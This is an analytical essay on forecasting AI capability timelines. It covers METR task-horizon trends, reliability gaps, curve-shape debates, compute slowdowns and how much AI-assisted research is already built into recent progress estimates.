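Naam argues that this is happening. He calculates that AI agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. At that success rate, the index-based estimates of METR horizons are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. Naam says the gap has been growing. If it stayed at 33-fold, it would add five doublings, which at 4.2 months each would move the 80% date from early 2028 to about the end of 2029.

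OpenAI's data are less one-sided. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates on the company's own research tasks in March and October 2026. The last two rows of the table are calculated from a logistic curve through each month's two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
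| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On OpenAI's real tasks, agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The task length at which they succeed 50% of the time doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time barely changed, which agrees with Naam.

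Part of the explanation may be that length is only one source of difficulty in this work. OpenAI found that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If agents fail at some kinds of work regardless of length, their success rate on short tasks can stay below 80% while they improve rapidly on other kinds. Researchers may also give agents harder problems as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress at every length.

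The gap at 50% is also unsurprising. Todd's 30 to 40 hours is about 16 times the 2.2 hours in the table. METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers would suggest a ratio of 5 to 18, because OpenAI's researchers know their own systems. The gap at 80% is about twice as large, so Naam's criticism is stronger for anyone who needs reliable AI than for a forecast of the 50% horizon.

If the trends in the two rows continue, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks would reach one month (167 hours) around mid-2029, and the 80% horizon would reach it in the early 2040s. Both dates are extrapolated from seven months of data at a single company, and the 80% extrapolation goes well beyond the lengths in the table. The later date could change by many years if success on short tasks rose by just a few percentage points.

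## What moves the task-length date: target, curve shape and compute growth

The dates in the previous section depend on three assumptions: that a one-month horizon is long enough, that each doubling of the horizon takes as long as the one before, and that developers' computing power keeps growing as it has. A forecaster can change any of these without assuming that AI speeds up AI research, so all three belong to the baseline.

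As with compute thresholds, an error in the pace of growth moves the date more than an equal error in the target. Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o1 about eight doublings short of one-month tasks, which would take 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. A target twice as long would add seven months, and a doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years. But forecasters' targets differ by a factor of hundreds, while their doubling times differ by a factor of about two.

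### How long a horizon is enough

A system that completes half of the tidy, month-long tasks in a test falls well short of an automated coder. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* grants that an AI able to do anything a person can do remotely in a month could automate much of the economy, since few jobs require planning much further ahead. But METR's tasks come from software engineering and related fields, so the post denies that the trend predicts such an AI within five years. A commenter on the post replies that an AI able to complete even self-contained software projects, the kind a smart intern might finish in a first month, would make AGI within a few years much more plausible. The two positions are compatible, because a one-month horizon on such tasks can be strong evidence that full automation is near even though it falls short of it.

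Part of the gap comes from reliability. METR uses a 50% success rate because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly, as Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* explains, but many tasks require a higher one. On the success curve from the previous section, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the 90% horizon is a thirteenth. Reaching a one-month horizon therefore takes 2.3 more doublings at 80% than at 50%, and 3.7 more at 90%. At 99% it takes 7.7 more, though METR's data provide little evidence about success rates that high.

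How much reliability a company needs depends on how easily it can spot failures. If automatic tests catch a bad result, the company can run the agent again, and a 50% success rate may be good enough. But retrying only helps when failure is partly due to chance. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so more retries would not have completed those tasks.

Correcting for missing context adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, the gap between METR's contractors and the regular maintainers of its software. Also requiring an 80% success rate brings the total to 4.6 to 6.5 doublings. These would take 18 to 26 months at four months per doubling, or 32 to 46 months at seven. The total is probably too high, because an agent that knew the software as well as a maintainer would also fail less often, so adding the two corrections counts some of the difficulty twice.

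Messiness is harder to convert into doublings. Most forecasters therefore choose a longer horizon on METR's tidy tasks to cover everything the tasks leave out, instead of adding up separate corrections. In the AI 2027 forecast, Lifland required a ten-year horizon for a superhuman coder to allow for the limits of METR's tests, while Jurkovic required only a month and a half. Kokotajlo has cut his requirement for an automated coder from three years to one. These horizons are all for 80% success.

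The table shows how much time each requirement adds to the date of a one-month horizon at the same success rate. A year here means 2,000 working hours.

| Required horizon | Working hours | Doublings beyond one month | Extra wait at 4 months each | Extra wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month and a half (Jurkovic) | 250 | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
| One year (Kokotajlo, revised) | 2,000 | 3.6 | 14 months | 25 months |
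| Three years (Kokotajlo, earlier) | 6,000 | 5.2 | 21 months | 36 months |
| Ten years (Lifland, in AI 2027) | 20,000 | 6.9 | 28 months | 48 months |
| A hundred years | 200,000 | 10.2 | 41 months | 72 months |

Kokotajlo's cut in the target horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by six months at the fast pace and eleven at the slow one. Raising the target from one month to one year makes a larger difference. In the previous section, an 80% horizon of one month arrived in early 2028 or spring 2029, depending on the doubling time. An 80% horizon of one year would follow in spring 2029 or spring 2031.

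Kokotajlo takes the last row seriously. Writing for AI Futures Project in December 2025, he wondered whether automating coding would require a horizon of one month at 80% reliability or one of a hundred years. Nobody has data to settle this, because no AI system has yet replaced a coding staff at any horizon. He would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, if someone had measured it every six months for the past few years. Until such a series exists, the required horizon is a guess, and choosing ten years instead of one month delays the forecast date by two to four years.

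### The argument for a steepening curve

On an exponential trend, the horizon is always finite, so people still do better than AI at tasks beyond some length. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to eventually outperform people at coding tasks of every length. If so, the horizon becomes infinite on some date, which cannot happen on an exponential trend.

Kokotajlo gives the example of an AI that almost always completes tasks that take a professional ten years. It would be strange if that AI needed four more doublings of task length, and perhaps two more years, to learn to do 160-year tasks. Whatever lets it plan, remember and correct itself over ten years should carry over to longer projects. Kwa and colleagues also accept that AGI would have an infinite horizon, meaning that it could complete tasks of any length, not that it could do anything.

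The AI 2027 forecasters turned the idea into a rule under which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time D and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take

D · (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches D / a. If a is 0.1, infinitely many doublings fit into the time ten would take at the original pace.

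The curve could also bend the other way. According to AI Futures Project, doublings can get easier or harder in the forecaster Peter Wildeford's model, but the model does not include the automation of AI research or any change in the growth of compute or labour. Its dates are therefore baseline dates. The next table shows how a model of this kind behaves, though it isn't his forecast. It starts from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026, with a first doubling of 131 days.

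| 50% horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | April 2027 | June 2027 | August 2027 |
| One year | January 2028 | September 2028 | October 2029 |
| Ten years | July 2028 | December 2029 | June 2032 |
| A hundred years | November 2028 | February 2031 | February 2036 |
| Infinite | September 2029 | never | never |

The bend in the curve hardly changes the one-month date, because fewer than four doublings remain. The one-year date varies by 21 months depending on the bend, and the hundred-year date by more than seven years. The dispute about the curve therefore matters to a forecaster who requires ten years, but not to one who thinks a month is enough. If the curve is steep enough, the exact requirement makes little difference to the date. In the left-hand column, the hundred-year date comes only ten months after the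 one-year date.

### Objections to the steepening curve

The pseudonymous critic titotal, a computational physicist, examined the AI 2027 model line by line and rejected this rule in particular. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* discusses the criticisms at length. One criticism is that the time until the horizon becomes infinite, D / a, depends on neither the present horizon nor the target. With the forecasters' central inputs, a first doubling of 4.5 months and a reduction of 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. When a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

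The forecasters answer that they chose the 10% with AI's present horizons in mind and would have thought a steep curve much less likely if those horizons were still measured in nanoseconds. That is a fair reply to the nanosecond test, but it means the 10% is a judgement about where AI stands today, which the rule itself does not support.

The word "infinite" is also a problem, because METR records whether an agent succeeds, not whether it does better than a person would. People fail more often on longer tasks too, so an AI that beat every human at every length could still have a finite horizon on METR's measure, as the AI 2027 forecasters acknowledged. Kokotajlo prefers to define the horizon as the task length beyond which an employer is better off hiring a person. That horizon does become infinite once AI is better at everything, but METR doesn't measure it. So the argument that the horizon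 must eventually shoot up applies to Kokotajlo's definition, not to the METR trend that forecasters extend.

Even if the two quantities move together, the argument only establishes where the curve ends. The horizon curve might steepen gradually from now on, or stay exponential for years and then jump when researchers find some missing ability. Kokotajlo replies that a forecaster who doesn't know when the jump will come should still give it a probability that rises smoothly with time. This justifies some chance of an early date, but not a particular rate of steepening in 2026 and 2027.

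The rate has to come from a view about which tasks are hard, and neither the forecasters nor Titotal offer a measurement to support theirs. A reduction of 10% implies that going from one-week to one-year tasks takes little more than half as long as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. The forecasters find this plausible because a year-long project may need few skills that a week-long one doesn't. Titotal finds the opposite more plausible, because an amateur can get through a week's programming by following tutorials, whereas a year-long project calls for someone with long experience. Today's systems also learn from enormous numbers of examples, and far fewer exist for long projects than for short ones.

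The existing data don't settle the curve's shape either. Titotal fitted two steepening curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 2025 measurements, and both matched the eleven data points about equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Hilton objected in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* to giving such fits much weight, and gave 5% as an example of too much. One of the forecasters largely agreed with him about the data, but replied that they include the steepening curve mainly for conceptual reasons.

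Newer measurements do show acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures, including METR's 50% horizon, show strong evidence of a speed-up. Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models, which fits a single increase in pace around 2024 better than continuously shortening doubling times.

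Kokotajlo leaned towards a similar reading in December 2025, even though it counts against the curve he prefers. He noted that progress had sped up at the same time on other benchmarks, where the argument about infinite horizons doesn't apply. Companies had also begun spending far more in 2024 on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. He still thought it possible, though not likely, that the speed-up was the start of the final steep rise.

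A baseline should therefore use the exponential as its central case, with some weight on the curve bending either way. The argument from infinite horizons is a good reason to doubt that the exponential will hold up to hundred-year tasks, but a weak reason to change the date for one-month tasks.

### What the bend does in models with feedback

The published runs that isolate the shape of the curve all come from models that include research feedback, so their dates aren't baseline dates. Only the differences between those dates matter here.

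In AI Futures Project's model, Kokotajlo's settings give an automated coder in 2029. When he replaced only the steepening curve with a pure exponential, the date moved to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months that seems to have held since 2024, the exponential gives 2030. The choice of doubling time therefore moves the date by four years in his model, almost as much as the five years from the choice of curve.

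Kokotajlo doubts that he should have held everything else fixed. If the horizon keeps growing exponentially, "a horizon of one year" can't mean quite what it means on a curve that reaches infinity, so the requirement for an automated coder might also need to change. A lower requirement would remove some of the five-year delay.

The older AI 2027 model is less sensitive to the bend. With all inputs at their medians, it gives a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the steepening curve and 20 months later, in September 2028, on the exponential. One likely reason is the model's large speed-up from AI research, which AI Futures Project now thinks was overstated. Strong feedback shortens every remaining doubling, so removing some of them saves less time. The bend should therefore matter more in a model without feedback, other things being equal.

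METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* reports the widest range of dates. Kwa, its author, found that changing only the setting for how quickly doublings get easier or harder could move AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine this setting. His own model avoids the problem by leaving out time horizons and assuming no steepening.

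The 21-year range from one input is mostly a reason to avoid distant targets, rather than to give up on the method. In the table above, the same input moves the one-month date by about two months in either direction, because the trend has already covered most of the distance to that target.

### When compute stops growing as fast

Time horizons have risen while developers have used more and more computing power, both for final training runs and for experiments to improve their methods. Computing power can't keep growing at the same rate forever. AI Futures Project lists limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy, any of which could slow the rise in time horizons. Kwa and colleagues also expect limits on compute to slow it somewhat, but think developers will partly offset this by putting more effort into algorithms.

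One slowdown may come sooner, because companies raised spending on reinforcement learning from a low base. They could multiply it several times without a much larger budget while it was a small part of the total, but once it makes up a large share, it can only grow as fast as the budget does. For this reason, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* expects growth in the horizon to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also warns that a recent jump in results on agentic tasks is a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute may have caused it.

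Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to the horizon. They start from two equations:

horizon = F(A · C)

growth rate of A = constant · E^λ / A^β

C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. As before, dividing by A^β accounts for improvements getting harder to find as A rises. For A to grow at a steady rate, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total compute, the growth rates of A and C are both proportional to the growth rate of the total. The horizon's growth rate is too, provided that each 1% of extra effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. Halving the growth rate of compute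 then halves the growth rate of the horizon, which doubles its doubling time.

These equations include no research labour, human or AI. The model therefore excludes research feedback through AI labour, and its dates are baseline dates. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version with human researchers, in which halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, as long as hiring continues at its old pace.

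Whitfill and colleagues checked the fixed percentage on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use the same algorithms. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for family and benchmark differences, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by a little over a third. Most of these horizons are estimates from other benchmarks, and the gains level off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

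The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues afterwards. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Compared with the simple trend, a one-month task horizon at a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at an 80% success rate arrives seven years later.

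More distant milestones slip further because more of their doublings fall after the slowdown. If growth drops to a third of its old pace at the start of 2028, a milestone originally due in mid-2028 slips by one year, because its last half-year of progress now takes a year and a half. A milestone due in mid-2029 slips by three years, and one due in mid-2031 by seven.

The delays also depend on the assumption that the percentage is fixed. When Whitfill and colleagues let the returns to compute decline, as the levelling off suggests they might, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. If returns increase instead, the original delays are too long. Increasing returns could make the curve steepen, so the argument for a steepening curve is also a reason to expect less delay.

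A more basic weakness of their 2033 date is that it starts from the trend up to 2025. By February 2026 the longest measured horizon was already well above that trend. On the newer measurements, the one-month horizon at 50% arrives between mid-2027 and early 2028, before the projected slowdown or just as it begins, so the slowdown would delay it by a few months at most. The acceleration since 2024 also fits poorly with a model in which the horizon and compute both grow at constant rates, unless the acceleration was a one-time gain from reinforcement learning. The method is more useful for long targets. If growth drops to a third in 2028, as in the example above, the one-year horizon moves from September 2028 to spring 2030, and the ten-year horizon from late 2029 to late 2033.

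In METR's simpler model, Kwa assumes a much gentler slowdown. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. The yearly growth factor is 2 in 2030 and falls linearly to 1.25 by 2058. The number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and grows by 10% a year after that. If the horizon grows in proportion to compute, its growth in 2030 is still 73% of its earlier rate and doesn't fall to half that rate until the mid-2040s. On that path, the ten-year horizon is delayed by only a few months.

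The early part of Kwa's series may matter more than the late part. Its early growth of 2.6-fold a year is already slower than the 3.6-fold or more forecasters have measured for the largest training runs. If compute growth fell immediately from 3.6-fold to 2.6-fold a year and task-length growth slowed in strict proportion, the task-length doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 176, and the one-year horizon would arrive in August 2029, eleven months later.

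AI Futures Project found an effect of similar size when it revised its model, which includes feedback. Projecting slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff moved its median date for a superhuman coder about one year later. Kwa doubts that slower growth in compute and staff would be enough to stall progress. Developers have already scaled up several things in turn, from initial training on text to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and he thinks one or two more could keep progress going.

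## How much AI assistance the recent trends already contain

A forecast that extends a recent trend includes the effect of any help AI systems gave researchers during the years the trend covers, and leaves out only further increases in that help. The forecast date therefore excludes AI research feedback only if AI did little of the research that produced the trend.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project corrected its model to account for AI's contribution to recent progress. The group had treated the current pace of progress as what human researchers would achieve alone, an assumption it now calls increasingly false. The model uses past data to estimate how much a given gain in effective compute lengthens the time horizon. If it ignores AI's contribution to past growth, it overestimates the effect of each gain. It then adds AI research feedback, so it counts the same help twice and gives dates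 that are too early.

### Slopes before and after 2024

AI assistance contributed least to the oldest part of the time-horizon trend. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the horizon doubled about every 220 days, compared with every 196 days over the whole series and every 89 days since 2024.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows when AI help began to matter at one leading company. From 2023, staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their editors. The amount of code each engineer added to the company's shared codebase per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. According to Kwa (2026), this daily output reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

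The horizon trend steepened around 2024, about a year before this rise. Unless other companies got much more out of AI tools than Anthropic did, research feedback can't have started the acceleration.

### Reinforcement learning as the rival explanation

The timing of the speed-up fits the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning much better than it fits AI research feedback. If reinforcement learning was the cause, growth should slow as the room to scale it runs out. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Futures Project in December 2025, thought this slowdown could begin almost immediately. Feedback should instead make growth accelerate, because AI systems help more as they improve.

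The clearest test will therefore be how the slope changes after companies run out of room to scale reinforcement learning. If doubling times return to about seven months while AI does more of the research, reinforcement learning was the main cause of the faster trend. If they stay near four months, feedback becomes a more plausible cause, though a naturally steepening curve would look the same. METR's tasks can't currently provide this test because they don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Broader indices give conflicting results for the latest models. Todd's best guess is that this is because Anthropic's index includes more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics.

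Comparing companies would also help show whether the speed-up came from reinforcement learning or from AI assistance. Reinforcement learning methods spread through the industry, but only companies with strong in-house AI agents get much research help from those agents. If companies with weak agents sped up just as much, that would point to reinforcement learning.

### What companies and trials have measured

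Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company reviewed internal records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, meaning it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from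 less than 1% in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area.

These figures describe who does the work rather than how fast research moves, and Anthropic's claims about speed are more modest. Its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, put the acceleration "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the company's overall pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covers the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it still did not believe the pace had doubled.

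Controlled trials have found smaller effects, although on older systems. In early 2025, METR randomly decided which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. AI made the developers about 20% slower, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster. A later METR study found that AI made coding 4% to 20% faster. METR thinks this is too low, because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. By 2026, developers were so reluctant to give up AI that METR could not run a randomised trial. Its survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a gain of 26% for software development across published studies.

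Kokotajlo uses this evidence to estimate that present coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, is 2. He treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound and gives some weight to Anthropic's survey. He also considers a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that AI speeds up all the human labour in AI research by a factor of 1.7. His estimate of 2 is a judgement, but a reasonable one given how badly the developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed.

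Kokotajlo also estimates that the gain, meaning uplift minus one, doubles every five months. Working backwards from an uplift of 2 in August 2026 gives 1.5 in March 2026, 1.25 in October 2025 and 1.06 at the end of 2024. OpenAI's spending suggests a similarly late rise. A chart from an OpenAI report, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

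### From lines of code to research speed

If a researcher spends half the working day on code and AI makes that half eight times faster, a 16-hour project takes nine hours, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double the researcher's speed. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the part of a process that hasn't been sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

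Researchers can get around part of this limit by choosing work that needs more code, for example by running more analyses. Kwa allows for this with a standard economic formula:

researcher uplift = M^β

If code output has risen by a factor of 8 (M) and coding took half of working time before AI (β), the uplift is 2.8. The result changes little if coding and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. This estimate is probably too high, because AI writes longer code for the same purpose. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by 1.8 reduces the increase in output from 8 to 4.4, and the uplift to about 2. Some of the new code is also barely useful, such as a diagram of a project's tasks that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

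Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. Kwa uses a rule from Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this rule, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes research only 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. An eightfold increase in code is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement that research isn't moving twice as fast. The calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, research would be 1.9 times as fast.

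AI may also be doing the easier part of the research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. Two tests fit this comparison. In the first, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In the second, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and started the agents from code that contributors had already improved dozens of times. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions there.

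### How much of the slope is AI help

These estimates make it possible to correct the recent slope for AI help. If the horizon grows in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and each year physical compute grows 3.6-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold, then algorithms account for 46% of the growth. AI help affects only that part. The table shows what the doubling times would have been without AI help.

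| Average speed-up of algorithmic research over the period | Measured doubling time of 89 days | Measured doubling time of 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 93 days | 137 days |
| 1.3 | 100 days | 147 days |
| 1.8 | 112 days | 165 days |

The top row is the most realistic for Time Horizon 1.1, whose newest model came out in November 2025. Applying Kwa's formulas to Anthropic's code output gives an overall speed-up of less than 1.3 in the last quarter of 2025, and far less before then. Removing AI help therefore lengthens the doubling time by only a few days.

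For feedback alone to explain the fall in doubling time from 196 to 89 days, AI would have had to make algorithmic progress 3.6 times as fast, on average, over 2024 and 2025. Anthropic did not claim even a doubling of that speed in August 2026. The split between compute and algorithms is uncertain, but no plausible split would let feedback explain the whole change. The recent trend therefore contains nearly as little feedback as the old one, and the main reason to distrust it as a baseline is that reinforcement learning may have steepened it temporarily.

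Slopes fitted to newer models will contain more AI assistance. If AI now makes algorithmic research 1.8 times as fast, a doubling time of 131 days measured over 2026 would correspond to 165 days without AI help.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

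return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes staff and compute. Both had been roughly tripling each year, so the researchers set this factor to 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points, so the last factor is 6.5. The product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

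Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI gave no help then and gives a fourfold uplift now, the uplift has grown by 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. Kwa's estimate of a 1.8-fold uplift to the overall pace would mean growth of less than 4% per point.

The comparison with 15% is uncertain. The researchers list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, which would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. The gain per point has also probably been increasing. In a note on the paper published by METR (2026),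 two of its authors say that the calibration is very loose and that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

A trend can include feedback from AI even if the result is below the threshold. While compute and staff keep growing, AI help can speed up progress even if it can't sustain the acceleration alone. The speed-up may also be limited to work that computers can check easily, such as optimising code. Time horizons would then rise faster than abilities in other fields, because METR measures them mostly on software tasks.

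Forecasters in 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely effective compute was to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That growth would be three times as fast as in the earlier period, when AI gave researchers little help. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

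Participants also estimated how the answer would change if AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Both groups expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements made after a model's initial training. These include reinforcement learning, so a threefold acceleration would not by itself prove that AI help with research had caused it. The medians are only a rough guide, because there were 18 participants and some of them disagreed by orders of magnitude on several questions.

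### Choosing a slope for a baseline

A baseline should take its slope from models released up to the end of 2025 and use later models only to set the starting level. The starting level needs no correction for past AI help, because the abilities that help produced already exist and a baseline excludes only what further help would add. For targets several years away, the baseline should switch to the pre-2024 slope when compute for reinforcement learning is likely to stop growing faster than total compute.

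The table applies this rule to the 50% horizon, starting from 12 hours in February 2026. The middle row assumes the switch comes at the end of 2026.

| Doubling time | One-month horizon | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 131 days throughout | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 131 days, then 220 from 2027 | October 2027 | December 2029 |
| 220 days throughout | May 2028 | July 2030 |

The middle row is the best central case. A forecaster who wants to be certain of excluding feedback can use the bottom row, but that row also removes any gains from reinforcement learning, so its dates are probably too late. Holding AI help at its mid-2026 level requires a faster trend than any in the table. If that help makes algorithmic research 1.8 times as fast, the doubling time falls from 131 days to about 96, and the one-year horizon arrives around the start of 2028 unless reinforcement learning slows first.

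## How many years feedback takes off the date

AI systems can shorten only the part of the wait that remains when they begin to speed up research. This explains much of the difference in how many years forecasters say feedback takes off the date.

### A worked model

In the six-year example from the opening section, which is arithmetic and not a forecast, compute and software each add 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and doubling software progress after year 3 saves one year. If software progress becomes five times as fast instead, the total rises to 3.0 orders of magnitude a year, the last three take one year, and the milestone arrives at year 4.

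Let R be the years left on the baseline when feedback starts, s the share of progress that comes from software, and m the factor by which feedback multiplies software progress. Then

years saved = R · s(m − 1) / (1 + s(m − 1))

The fraction is always less than one, so the saving can never exceed R. The table gives the years saved in the six-year example.

| Software progress becomes | Feedback starts after year 1 | After year 3 | After year 5 |
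|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 5 times as fast | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 times as fast | 4.1 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Infinitely fast | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

AI research feedback can take more years off a late baseline date than an early one. If AI doubles the pace of software progress from the start of 2029, a baseline date of 2032 moves to 2031, and a baseline date of 2050 moves to 2043.

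The same formula applies to the central dates from the previous section, October 2027 for a one-month horizon and December 2029 for a one-year horizon. In October 2026, the first date is only a year away. If algorithms supply 46% of progress, as in the earlier calculation, and AI immediately doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the one-month horizon would arrive about four months sooner and the one-year horizon about a year sooner.

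Feedback is more likely to build up gradually than to start all at once. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy has a toy model of this in a footnote. He lets x be the share of the distance still to go and sets the speed at 1/x, so progress is twice as fast with half the distance left and ten times as fast with a tenth left. The full distance then takes half as long to cover. If only software speeds up this way and compute keeps its old pace, the six-year wait falls to 3.7 years. The first half of the distance takes 2.5 years instead of 3, and the second half takes 1.1 instead of 3, so about four fifths of the time saved comes in the second half.

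These figures all assume that doubling research effort doubles the pace of software progress for as long as the effort lasts. That is too generous if improvements get harder to find, which happens faster with a higher exponent β in Kwa's model. Permanently doubling effort then speeds up progress at first, but researchers use up the easier improvements sooner and the growth rate falls back towards its old value. Doubling effort at year 3 saves about eight months instead of twelve if β is 0.3, the bottom of Kwa's range, and three or four months if β is 1, the top.

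### Davidson's shift from 2053 to 2043

Davidson kept Cotra's approach to the compute requirement but replaced her fixed rates of progress with a simulation. He divided cognitive work into tasks and made the share that AI can perform depend on the effective compute of the largest training run. In his best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of tasks once that run reaches the equivalent of 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and all of them at 10³⁶.

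As in Kwa's model, people concentrate on the tasks that AI has not taken over. If AI does half the tasks, total output at least doubles, and it can rise eightfold if AI also does far more of the automated work than people did. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 64. The top of each range depends on how well extra work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others, and Davidson has only weak evidence for the value he chose for this.

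He applied this rule to software research, hardware research and the economy as a whole. Automation in his model therefore improves algorithms and chips, which is research feedback, but it also raises the money available for training runs, which is not.

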